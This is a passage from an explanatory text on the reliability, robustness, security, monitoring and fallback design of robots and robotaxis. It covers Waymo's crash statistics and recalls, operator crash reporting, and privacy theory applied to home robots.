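The best-known use of this bound is in Kalra and Paddock's (2016) RAND report, *Driving to Safety*, which calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing three by this rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years. At the time of the report, Google's fleet of 55 cars had covered 1.3 million miles.

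This is the easiest version of the question because it assumes a perfect record, and one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, enough for 96 deaths at the human rate. Showing that the cars are 20% better than people, with a good chance of detecting the difference if it exists, would take 11 billion miles. If the improvement were only 5%, it would take 215 billion. Less severe events are much easier to study because they are more common. Driving 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate, and 1.6 million miles without a reported crash would be enough to show the same for crashes.

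The website Driverless Future argues that the right count is fatal crashes, not deaths, which would raise the required distance from 275 million miles to 291 million. This correction is fair but small. Thomas (2016) sets a more important condition in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a mailing list on system safety. The test miles have to cover the same range of conditions as human driving, in the same proportions. A million miles on dry suburban streets don't represent American driving, just as 3,000 deliveries from one tidy cabinet don't represent bathrooms in general. Kalra and Paddock also note that the human death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that matched the drivers of one decade might not match those of the next.

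RAND's researchers concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting the cars on sale, and recommended adding simulation, scenario tests and closely watched pilot schemes. Fleets are now larger than the 100 cars in RAND's calculation. By December 2025 Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in San Francisco alone, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). On RAND's round-the-clock schedule, a thousand cars would cover 275 million miles in fifteen months, but would need about fifty years to cover 11 billion. These cars already carry paying passengers on public roads, so the evidence RAND wanted before release is being collected afterwards.

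### Backup sensors and shared causes

Because high reliability is hard to prove by testing, engineers often try to achieve it by combining less reliable parts. For example, if two sensors each fail once in 1,000 uses and one can take over from the other, both fail together in 0.001 × 0.001 of uses, or once in a million, provided their failures are independent. Testing each sensor 3,000 times would then seem to support a claim that would otherwise require three million trials.

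The catch is the word "independently". Two cameras on one robot can share a power supply, a clock, a calibration routine and the steam from the same hot shower. Engineers usually describe this with the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from causes that disable all the components at once. For two sensors that each fail with probability p, the probability that both fail is

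βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p = 0.001 and β = 5%, the shared part is 0.00005 and the independent part is less than 0.000001. The pair therefore fails about 51 times in a million uses, which is about twenty times less often than one sensor but some fifty times more often than in the calculation that ignored shared causes. Adding a third sensor doesn't help much.

| Failures of all sensors per million uses | No shared causes | 5% shared | 15% shared |
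|---|---|---|---|
| Two sensors | 1 | 51 | 151 |
| Three sensors | 0.001 | 50 | 150 |

Assuming that 5% of failures have a shared cause may be optimistic. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations to identify failures with a common cause. Reliability handbooks had put the shared fraction at 5% to 7% for the equipment they studied, which included shutdown valves, gas detectors and fire dampers. Hauge and colleagues suggested 11% to 20%. The rates varied a lot between installations, and some of the groups contained only a few dozen failures. A gas detector on a Norwegian platform also differs from a robot's camera, so these figures shouldn't be used directly in a calculation for a home robot. They are still a reason to distrust any such calculation that assumes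 no shared causes, or assumes a small share without evidence.

Avižienis and colleagues explain that two identical channels protect well against hardware faults, because physical parts tend to break at different times, but poorly against software and other design faults that reappear whenever the same input does. If two copies of one neural network are shown the two brown bottles, both will pick the same wrong bottle. The remedy for conventional software is to have separate teams write different versions. That may not be enough for learned software, because seemingly separate sensing channels can share training data, among other things, according to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*.

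### Why a reliable machine may be unsafe

Safety means keeping the risk of harm within acceptable bounds, whether or not the task gets done. A robot that never moves has zero reliability, but it can still count as safe. However, people may come to depend on the task. If the woman with Parkinson's disease can't reach the cabinet herself and nobody else is at home, a motionless robot leaves her without her medicine, so its failure to move is safe only if someone has planned for it.

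The opposite case is a robot that carries out a dangerous instruction without fail. Rachman and colleagues picture a person asking a robot for a bath that is "nice and toasty". Suppose the robot takes this to mean 60 degrees and fills the tub to exactly that temperature every evening. It is perfectly reliable when judged against its instruction, but it will scald whoever gets in. It would also pass a reliability test written from the same faulty specification. More precise control or a better thermometer wouldn't help, because the robot's goal is wrong.

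Reliability is measured by counting failures, but assessing safety also requires judging how much harm each one does. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure minor if its harm is about as great as the benefit of the service, and catastrophic if the harm is incomparably greater. A robot that leaves a towel unfolded every day may be safer than one that drops a kettle once a year.

Even a count limited to harmful failures would not settle whether a machine is safe. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, objects to judging self-driving cars only by whether they crash less than people do overall. A fleet could reduce total injuries while shifting risk from passengers to pedestrians, or while driving in ways that would be considered negligent in a person.

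### Robustness

Reliability describes performance under stated conditions. Robustness is the degree to which performance holds up when conditions differ from those the developers trained for or tested. A factory arm that places a million parts without an error may miss every part after someone replaces the lamp above it. That arm was highly reliable but not robust. A home robot that fails one task in ten, whether rooms are bright or dark, tidy or cluttered, is robust because its performance stays the same, even though that performance is poor.

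The boundary between reliability and robustness depends on what the maker promises. The arm's errors under the new lamp are a robustness problem if its specification mentions only the original lamp, but a reliability problem if the maker widens the specification to "any normal factory lighting". A company can therefore make a machine look more reliable by describing its operating domain more narrowly, which is acceptable as long as buyers read the description.

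Avižienis and colleagues define robustness as dependability with respect to external faults, those that reach a system from its surroundings. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, stress that evidence of robustness to one kind of change doesn't establish robustness to another. A vision system that copes with blurred images may still fail in fog. They argue that a claim of robustness should name the system, the behaviour it must maintain, the change in conditions and the lowest acceptable result. Makers like the phrase "robust to real-world conditions", which specifies none of these.

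### Security

All the calculations so far treat failures as random. Security is protection against people who deliberately misuse, alter or spy through a system, and their actions aren't random. A fault that shows up once in ten million deliveries hardly affects a robot's reliability, but someone who discovers what triggers it can trigger it at will in every robot that runs the same software. Similarly, an attacker may be able to make two sensors fail together even if they practically never do so by accident. So even when a long failure-free record shows that a machine is reliable in ordinary use, it is poor evidence of how the machine would withstand an attack that nobody has tried yet.

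An intruder can also do harm without making the robot fail at its task. Avižienis and colleagues divide security into confidentiality, integrity (no improper changes to the system) and availability for authorised use. A stranger who secretly watches through the robot's camera violates only confidentiality. The robot still delivers the tablets on time, so its reliability statistics don't change.

In machines that move, security breaches and safety failures often have the same result. Feng and colleagues give the example of a distance sensor that misreads the scene because of an unlucky reflection or deliberate interference. The collision that follows is the same, and an automatic brake that doesn't depend on that sensor may prevent it in either case. The two causes require different preparation. Engineers can estimate how often reflections occur and add margins. To guard against attackers,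 they have to restrict who can send commands, check that software is genuine, and assume that an attacker will adapt to whatever they do.

### Monitors and independent safety controllers

Developers who can't remove every fault or prove that few remain can still limit the effects of faults with runtime monitors, which are programs or devices that check the machine while it works. The simplest is a watchdog, a timer that the main program has to reset every fraction of a second. If the program hangs, the timer runs out and triggers a protective response. Other monitors compare the force on a joint with a limit, compare two sensors with each other, or reject commands based on outdated measurements.

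An independent safety controller, such as one that caps grip force, goes further because it can overrule the learned model. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that the model be unable to override the controller, and that the controller keep working if the network connection fails. Nobody can check everything a large neural network might do, but the controller is simple enough for a team to check thoroughly that it never allows more than a certain force.

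Such protection has to be fast. If an arm moves at half a metre per second and a hand appears ten centimetres in front of it, the robot has 0.2 seconds to detect the hand and stop. A crude onboard controller that does both in 0.1 seconds will prevent the collision, but a far more intelligent one on a remote server that takes 0.3 seconds will respond too late.

A monitor also has to be independent of the controller it checks. If both run on the same computer, the monitor stops when that computer stops, and if both use the same camera, a smear on the lens affects both. Shared causes like these make a controller and its monitor more likely to fail together, just as they do with two sensors.

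A monitor can miss a real failure or raise a false alarm, and reducing either kind of mistake usually involves a trade-off. Suppose a robot makes a dangerous error in 100 out of 100,000 tasks. A monitor catches 99% of these errors but also interrupts 1% of the tasks that were going well. Only one dangerous error now gets through, but the monitor stops 999 good tasks, so false alarms outnumber real ones by about ten to one. The share of tasks completed correctly drops from 99.9% to 98.9%, which makes the robot a hundred times safer but about eleven times as likely to leave a job undone. Fewer tasks are lost if the robot can resume after a false alarm. If each alarm requires a call to a technician, the owner may well switch the monitor off.

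### Fallback, and why no stop is always safe

An alarm is useful only if the machine has a fallback, something better to do than carry on. For an ordinary factory arm, bolted to the floor behind a fence, the classic fallback is to stop. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish a fail-stop system, which fails only by halting, from a fail-safe system, which fails only in ways that do minor harm. For the bolted arm the two are nearly the same, which may be why people readily assume that an emergency stop button makes any robot safe.

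None of the obvious ways to stop a robot is safe in every situation. Cutting the power makes a two-legged robot collapse, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. Freezing its joints in the middle of a step also makes it fall, because its body is already moving forward and the next foot has to come down to catch it. A robot on a stable base can freeze without falling over, but a patient it is holding stays in the air, and fingers it has trapped stay trapped. Opening its hands would free the fingers but drop the patient. Lowering the load gently is dangerous if a child is underneath.

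The right fallback therefore depends on the state of the robot and its surroundings. The robot may need to take one more step and crouch, put the patient back on the bed, or back away slowly with reduced force. But it needs working sensors, motors and software to choose and carry out that response, and one of these has probably just failed. This is the main difficulty with balancing and load-bearing machines, and designers can only reduce it, because no monitor removes it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends reserving enough battery power for a safe recovery and keeping balance and braking on the robot itself. It also favours mechanical measures such as light limbs, rounded surfaces and clutches that slip under excessive force, which limit harm even when every onboard computer malfunctions.

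BSI, the British standards body, noted in a proposal for new rules that companies already use machines that balance actively, but that existing standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks do not address the hazards of these machines. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* is meant to fill this gap. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It was still a committee draft in 2026, and it applies only to workplaces that keep the public out. Home robots fall under other standards.

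### Sound parts, unsound system

Testing every component thoroughly is necessary but not enough to avoid these problems, because each component works correctly only under certain assumptions, and another component may violate those assumptions without being faulty itself.

A robot can become unsafe without any part being broken. Suppose a vision system locates people to within a centimetre, as its developers promised, but takes 0.3 seconds to do so. The planning software also passes all its tests, and it never steers the arm into anyone as long as its information is no more than 0.1 seconds old. When the two are combined, a hand moving at one metre per second is 30 centimetres from the position the planner uses. Or suppose an owner fits a heavier tool that doubles the moving mass of the arm. With the same brakes, the arm needs twice the distance to stop, but the safety controller still allows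 for the old distance. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* therefore asks that components exchange their assumptions along with their results, including how old a measurement is and how long a command stays valid.

The same thing can happen to a whole fleet. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out its traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation first. This precaution is sensible for one car at a dark signal, and it had worked in smaller outages. But that day the cars encountered more than 7,000 dark signals. Requests piled up, replies came late, and waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service and had its cars pull over, then brought them back to their depots in waves.

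The power cut affected hundreds of cars at once and strained the confirmation system that was supposed to help them. A risk calculation that treated each car's problems as independent would have missed this shared cause. Stopping is a reasonable fallback when a single car runs into trouble, but Axios warned that hundreds of stationary robotaxis could block emergency vehicles in an earthquake or a fire.

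Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages, so that they can cross junctions with less hesitation when the traffic lights are out. This addresses power cuts but not other problems that could disrupt many cars at once. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed to photographs of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a particular order, which is hard to arrange if the software and remote staff handle each car separately.

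## How reliable robotaxis and learning robots have proved

Waymo publishes how far its driverless cars travel and how often they crash, so outsiders can compare them with human drivers. Evidence on robots with learned control is mostly success rates from much smaller trials.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, or about 180 crashes in total instead of about 1,020.

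The human figure is an estimate, because nobody can observe how people would have driven the same miles. Waymo starts from police crash records and mileage data for the areas where it operates, and counts only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most, because crowded districts usually have more crashes per mile than quiet ones. It also raises the human count of injury crashes, since an estimated 32% of them are not reported to the police. The method follows a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered the first 56.7 million miles.

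Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes in which an airbag deployed, and these were also 82% rarer.

The human and Waymo totals both count vehicles involved in crashes, not crashes. A collision between two human drivers adds two to the human total, while a collision between a Waymo car and a human driver adds one to Waymo's. Counting human crashes instead would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are, because the average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles.

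Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so its total includes many in which another driver hit a robotaxi. This probably explains why the improvement varies so much by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes, 96% fewer than the 404 the benchmark predicts. In front-to-rear collisions, where a car can't do much about an inattentive driver behind it, they had 88, which is 48% fewer than the predicted 169. The comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, such as when a robotaxi stops abruptly and two other cars collide while avoiding it. Police data on human drivers have the same gap.

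### The Insurance Institute's study

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), based its comparison on the crash reports that operators of self-driving cars filed with the US government for 2021 to 2024. After the researchers removed duplicates, incidents off public roads and crashes under manual control, 736 crashes remained. Many were trivial, because the rules at the time required operators to report even slight contact.

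The researchers judged from each crash's description whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, or 22%. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver, which had covered about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%).

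Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles, where 1.9 would be expected at the human rate. With so few crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times as high, so the figure is almost no evidence either way. Waymo's cars have since driven 21 million miles in Austin, and Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes there.

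### Why the two figures differ

Most of the gap between 82% and 68% comes from comparing different kinds of crash. The 68% covers every crash serious enough to report, including those that caused only minor damage. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found an 81% reduction.

| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021–2024 |
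| Reduction in police-reportable crashes | Not a headline figure | 68% |
| Reduction in injury crashes | 82% | 81% |
| Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo and human | 0.67 and 3.77 | 0.28 and 1.49 |
| Treatment of unreported human crashes | Raises the human count | Drops Waymo crashes that people would not report |
| Human drivers compared | Weighted towards areas where Waymo drives | Whole urban areas |

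The nearly identical percentages for injuries come from different counts. Teoh and colleagues excluded many minor injuries, such as when people complained of pain but left the scene, and did not add unreported crashes to the human total, so their rates for both Waymo and human drivers are less than half those in Waymo's own analysis. The two methods have different weaknesses but gave about the same ratio, which is better evidence than either percentage alone.

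The choice of benchmark can matter a great deal. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' human rate is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5 in this difference. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, because Teoh and colleagues included Oakland and other surrounding areas, whereas Waymo gave more weight to the dense streets its cars use. The estimated reduction in injury crashes is 90% with Waymo's benchmark and 76% with Teoh and colleagues' rate.

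Unrecorded human crashes make Waymo's advantage look smaller than it is, which may also explain the low figure of 35% for all reportable crashes in San Francisco. Waymo (2025) points out in its release notes that Californian police data systematically miss crashes that only damage property. In Teoh and colleagues' data, crashes with injuries make up 53% of the human total in San Francisco but only 29% in Phoenix, as one would expect if many minor crashes in California went unrecorded.

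### Empty cars and bad drivers

One objection to both analyses is that robotaxis often drive empty, so there are fewer people to hurt. About half of the Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' reportable crashes were empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated this effect using crashes from all operators. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes in the comparison, against 66% of the crashes involving human-driven cars. When the driverless car had passengers, the share was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap.

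They don't explain why there are fewer crashes. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did. The public also benefits if fewer people are exposed to crashes, though Teoh and colleagues note that extra traffic from empty robotaxis could reduce or reverse that benefit.

A second objection is that some of the human drivers in the comparison were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues think it is legitimate to compare robotaxis with the way people actually drive, but stress that beating this average doesn't make a fleet "safe". Nobody has reliable data on how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so a crash rate for them is hard to calculate. Older cars can also make the human record worse. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million driverless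 miles with those for cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and still found 90% fewer injury claims for the driverless cars.

### Serious injuries and deaths

The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on very few events. Waymo's figures imply three such crashes, where the benchmark predicts about 58. Allowing for chance alone, a count of three is compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to about 99%. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and marks cases without an available report as "unknown". A few more confirmations would change the percentage noticeably but would not reverse the result.

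The evidence is still too thin to compare robotaxis with human drivers on deaths. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison of fatal crashes because it considers its mileage insufficient. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles they studied, but based on their data, human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.1 over that distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having none.

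At that rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. Waymo's category of serious crashes includes deaths, so at most three of its confirmed crashes were fatal. If the cars were only as safe as human drivers, they would still have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time by chance. Waymo's mileage has almost reached the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated in 2016, but their figure assumed no deaths and used a national death rate that included freeways.

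Estimates for particular groups of road users can also rest on very few crashes. In Teoh and colleagues' data, Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but this came from three crashes, and the interval ran from 0.38 to 3.7 times the human rate. In Waymo's larger dataset, its cars were in 9 crashes that injured cyclists, compared with the 65 expected from the benchmark.

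### What crash rates leave out

A robotaxi can behave dangerously without hitting anything. If it blocks an ambulance, the patient may die, but the incident won't appear in crash statistics. Hundreds of Waymo cars held up traffic during San Francisco's power cut, but this did not in itself raise the company's injury rate.

Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times in April 2026, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which the company filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced countermeasures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. According to the report, the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had put too much weight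 on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. New software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone. It resumed freeway driving from 25 June, and all affected cars had the update by 29 June.

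The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that eight incidents occurred in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. In a separate incident, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder, apparently to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Starting 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways until the company demonstrates an effective correction. The department's reason, quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026), was an "imminent hazard to public safety" where construction crews are at work.

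Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide. It had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). A new recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and at the end of November Waymo was still working on a final remedy. The company reports no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, so their crash rate would be zero, but that would do little to reassure a road worker who saw a driverless car come through the cones at speed.

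Recalls and investigations reveal other failures of this kind:

- *School buses.* Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for a bus but set off again before it had switched off its flashing lights or retracted its stop sign, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo updated the software. In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether that update had failed, because most of the violations it knew of came afterwards, as Claims Journal reports in *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).
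- *Floods.* On faster roads, cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, which NHTSA recorded as complete by 20 April.
- *Police directions.* One car obeyed an officer who was directing traffic, then had a collision after something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November.

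The number of recalls is a poor measure of reliability. A company that looks hard for faults may file more recalls than one that doesn't, and a recall can involve only an overnight software update. A better measure is whether the fault returned after the fix. The fault involving closed freeway lanes did return, and the one involving school buses seems to have returned too. The interim remedy for flooding restricted the conditions in which the cars could drive and postponed improving their ability to handle deep water.

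### Other roads, software and companies

Both crash comparisons exclude freeways, so neither could have revealed the freeway problem. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison. Its cars' record at city intersections gives little information about whether they will recognise a row of cones at 65 miles per hour. On freeways, speeds are higher, the signs are different, and stopping in a lane is more dangerous.

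Software versions cause a similar difficulty. Waymo's 271 million miles combine every version that has driven without a human driver since the service began. Waymo argues that splitting the data by version would leave too few crashes to analyse, and that most of the miles are recent. Both points are correct, but a passenger tomorrow will ride with one version, perhaps a new one, and its safety may differ from the combined record.

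At the benchmark rate of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, a new software version would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no worse than human drivers. Waymo (2026) reported that its fleet was driving over 4 million miles a week in March. The whole fleet would therefore need about three and a half weeks to check one version, provided that it had no serious crashes and the software didn't change during that time. Showing the same for fatal crashes would take far longer.

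Waymo assesses each version before release with simulations, tests and a "safety case", a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It later uses crash data to check whether that process works. This is sensible, and a good overall record is some evidence that the process catches dangerous versions. But the June update passed that process, and cars still entered closed lanes in October.

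One company's safety record is even harder to apply to another company. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. It had 6 of the 14 driving skills assessed and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly a thousand times as often as the average human driver. The tests focused on judging behaviour and were not ordinary commercial trips, so the ratio isn't directly comparable with Waymo's. Still, it is enough to refute the claim that self-driving cars as a class are safer than people.

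Outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for most of Waymo's competitors. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that operators have to report crashes but not mileage. Cruise, a former competitor, had 50 of the 159 reportable crashes in the study, but without its mileage, readers can't tell whether its cars had a high crash rate or simply drove a lot.

### Robots with learned control

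The best evidence for robots that handle objects is much thinner. Figure tested its robots in 30 unfamiliar homes, which is closer to ordinary use than a laboratory demonstration, and they completed 56% of the trials. The precision of that figure depends on how similar the results were within each home. If everything worked in some homes and nothing in others, the test would amount to 30 independent observations, and the 95% interval would run from about 38% to 74%. With 300 fully independent trials, it would run from about 50% to 62%. Both ranges are well below the success rate people would want for a robot handling medicine.

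LIBERO-Plus, one of the altered simulated benchmarks that Kadam and Parsa review, showed that a new camera angle can badly impair learned control. A simulator can repeat such a test thousands of times, but trials on real robots tend to be few because someone usually has to put the objects back after every attempt.

Suppose a real robot succeeds in 18 of 20 attempts, and in 14 of 20 after someone moves the lamp. The difference between 90% and 70% could easily be luck, because the 95% intervals, 68% to 99% and 46% to 88%, overlap widely. Testers would need about 60 attempts under each condition to have a good chance of detecting a real fall of that size. If a report says a robot "handled the new lighting" after 20 attempts, the test may just have been too small to reveal a problem.

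Long operation exposes problems that a set of twenty attempts can miss, such as worn joints, slow drift in calibration and situations that come up once a month. Figure's humanoid worked at BMW's plant for ten months, but calculating its failure rate would also require knowing how many parts it handled, how many it misplaced and how often a person stepped in. The robot also did a narrow job in a building that BMW had adapted for it, so the result is more like a robotaxi's record on one familiar route than evidence of how it would perform in homes.

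A robot's success rate and a robotaxi's injury rate measure different things. A robotaxi that pulls over and waits for help has failed its passenger, but Waymo's crash figures don't include that failure. Almost any robot trial would count a robot that gets stuck as a failure. However, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that a plain completion rate counts tasks the robot completed unsafely along with those it completed safely. A robot that knocks a kettle off the worktop while fetching someone's tablets would still be counted as successful.

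Robots also lack a human benchmark. Researchers can use police records to estimate how often people crash, but there are no comparable records of how often people drop a cup or pick up the wrong bottle. Robots also face a wider range of situations than cars do on the road. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* treats self-driving cars as a useful model for robot safety, but an incomplete one, because general-purpose robots have to follow open-ended instructions and touch objects whose properties they don't know in advance.

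If a thousand home robots each did twenty tasks a day, they would complete 7.3 million tasks in a year, enough to study fairly rare failures. But the results would apply only to the software, tasks and homes involved.

### Whether operators report their failures

All of these figures depend on companies fully reporting their own failures. Waymo considers it highly unlikely that its data is missing an injury or airbag crash, because the law requires it to report them and its cars' sensors register contacts. That is plausible for Waymo, but a legal duty doesn't guarantee a full report. Cruise, for example, failed to fully report the crash in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

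Even a crash report filed on time can leave out important facts. Jang used a language model to classify the descriptions that operators write and compared the results with the boxes they tick on the same forms. In at least 237 of the 512 crashes for which the form named a police agency, the description didn't mention the police. At least 20 of 112 descriptions of airbag crashes didn't mention the airbag. The wording also affected who seemed to have hit whom. In 26 crashes, the point of contact indicated that the self-driving car had struck the other party, but the language model classified only seven of the descriptions that way.

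Teoh and colleagues also relied on these descriptions, but found that companies had blacked out parts of nearly all of them and the whole text of some. They recommend standard categories for damage and injuries, limits on what companies may black out, and required monthly mileage reports. Reading every description by hand, as they did, will not be practical as fleets grow.

The federal crash reports cover vehicles on public roads, so they can't be used to estimate how often household robots fail. Robot makers largely choose which trials to publish, and leaving out failures inflates the success rate. A robot that succeeds in 18 of 20 published attempts has a 90% success rate, but if its maker discarded ten failed attempts as "set-up problems", the real figure is 60%. Owners should also know if a technician helped between attempts, for example by standing a bottle upright after the robot knocked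 it over, because they won't have that help at home.

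## Privacy around a machine that senses continuously

A home robot has to sense its surroundings almost all the time to avoid people, so it also picks up people who have nothing to do with its task. If it drops a bottle in a bathroom, the recording that shows its maker why also shows the bathroom. Whether this sensing violates people's privacy depends partly on how one defines privacy.

### Control, context and physical intrusion

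A common view is that privacy is control over personal data. On this view, the woman with Parkinson's disease has privacy if she decides who learns about her illness. Consent forms on websites and in apps rest on the same idea, that a company has respected users' privacy if it tells them what it does and lets them refuse, whatever it then does with the data.

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) proposed that information about people should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from, such as medicine, school or friendship. Nissenbaum's *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) explains that a norm has five parts: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and on what condition it passes. The condition might be consent, confidentiality or a court's warrant. When a robot's owner tells her pharmacist about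 her tremor, medical information about her passes from her to the pharmacist in confidence. If her robot sends the same fact to an advertiser, the sender, the recipient and the condition have all changed, which breaks the norm even if she once ticked a consent box.

Nissenbaum presumes in favour of established norms, but would accept a new practice that breaks them if it better serves the interests of those affected, general ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. In health care, those purposes can justify protecting a patient's privacy, because patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors or stay away. They can also justify overriding a patient's wishes, for example when health officials need to trace a contagious disease.

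Privacy can also mean freedom from physical intrusion into private space. Bell, Kwesi and colleagues (2025) note in *Is it always watching?* that social robots move around more than other connected devices, so they can eavesdrop on conversations or tamper with household objects.

The same event can violate privacy under one of these notions but not under another. If the robot, with its cameras off, enters the bathroom while its owner is in the bath, it intrudes on her but collects no images. If she has accepted terms that let the maker sell her movement logs to an insurer, she has formally exercised control, but the sale violates contextual integrity. If she is unconscious and the robot tells a paramedic which tablets she takes, she has no control over the disclosure, but hardly anyone would object to it.

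Secrecy is narrower than privacy, since it means that information doesn't flow at all. Nissenbaum argues that people who equate the two end up "trading" privacy against almost everything useful, even though a patient who describes her symptoms to her doctor gives up no privacy. Security also differs from privacy. Flawless encryption keeps strangers from seeing a robot's footage, but it doesn't protect privacy if the maker is entitled to sell that footage. Conversely, an attacker who disables a robot's brakes breaches its security without necessarily learning anything about anyone.

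Contextual integrity is now perhaps the leading academic theory of privacy, but Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), warns against making it a legal standard. To judge a new technology, a court would have to choose an older setting to compare it with, then decide whether any departure from the old norms serves good ends. Both steps leave room for argument, which favours companies with money and experience in court. A robot maker might compare its machine to a cleaner, who sees every room, while the owner might compare it to a hidden camera. Diamantis does not claim that any other theory would do better. The warning concerns courts, and the theory's five parts remain a useful checklist for working out how a robot has changed who learns what.

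### What the medicine errand leaves behind

The errand produces personal data at every stage. The recipients in this table are typical, but a robot that does all its computing on board would share less.

| Stage | Data | What someone could learn | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Sound and text of the request | That she takes tablets in the evening; who is visiting | Provider of the language model |
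| Images | Colour and depth pictures of each room | Names on labels, faces, people undressed | Maker, sometimes a remote expert |
| Map | Floor plan with furniture and objects | How many people sleep there; whether there is a hospital bed | Maker |
| Movement log | Times, routes, joint positions, grip forces | Daily routines, possible illnesses | Maker, repair staff |
| Cloud processing | Uploaded requests and intermediate results | Combinations of the above | Cloud provider |
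| Training set | Selected recordings with labels | Anything in the recordings | Contractors who label them, developers of later models |

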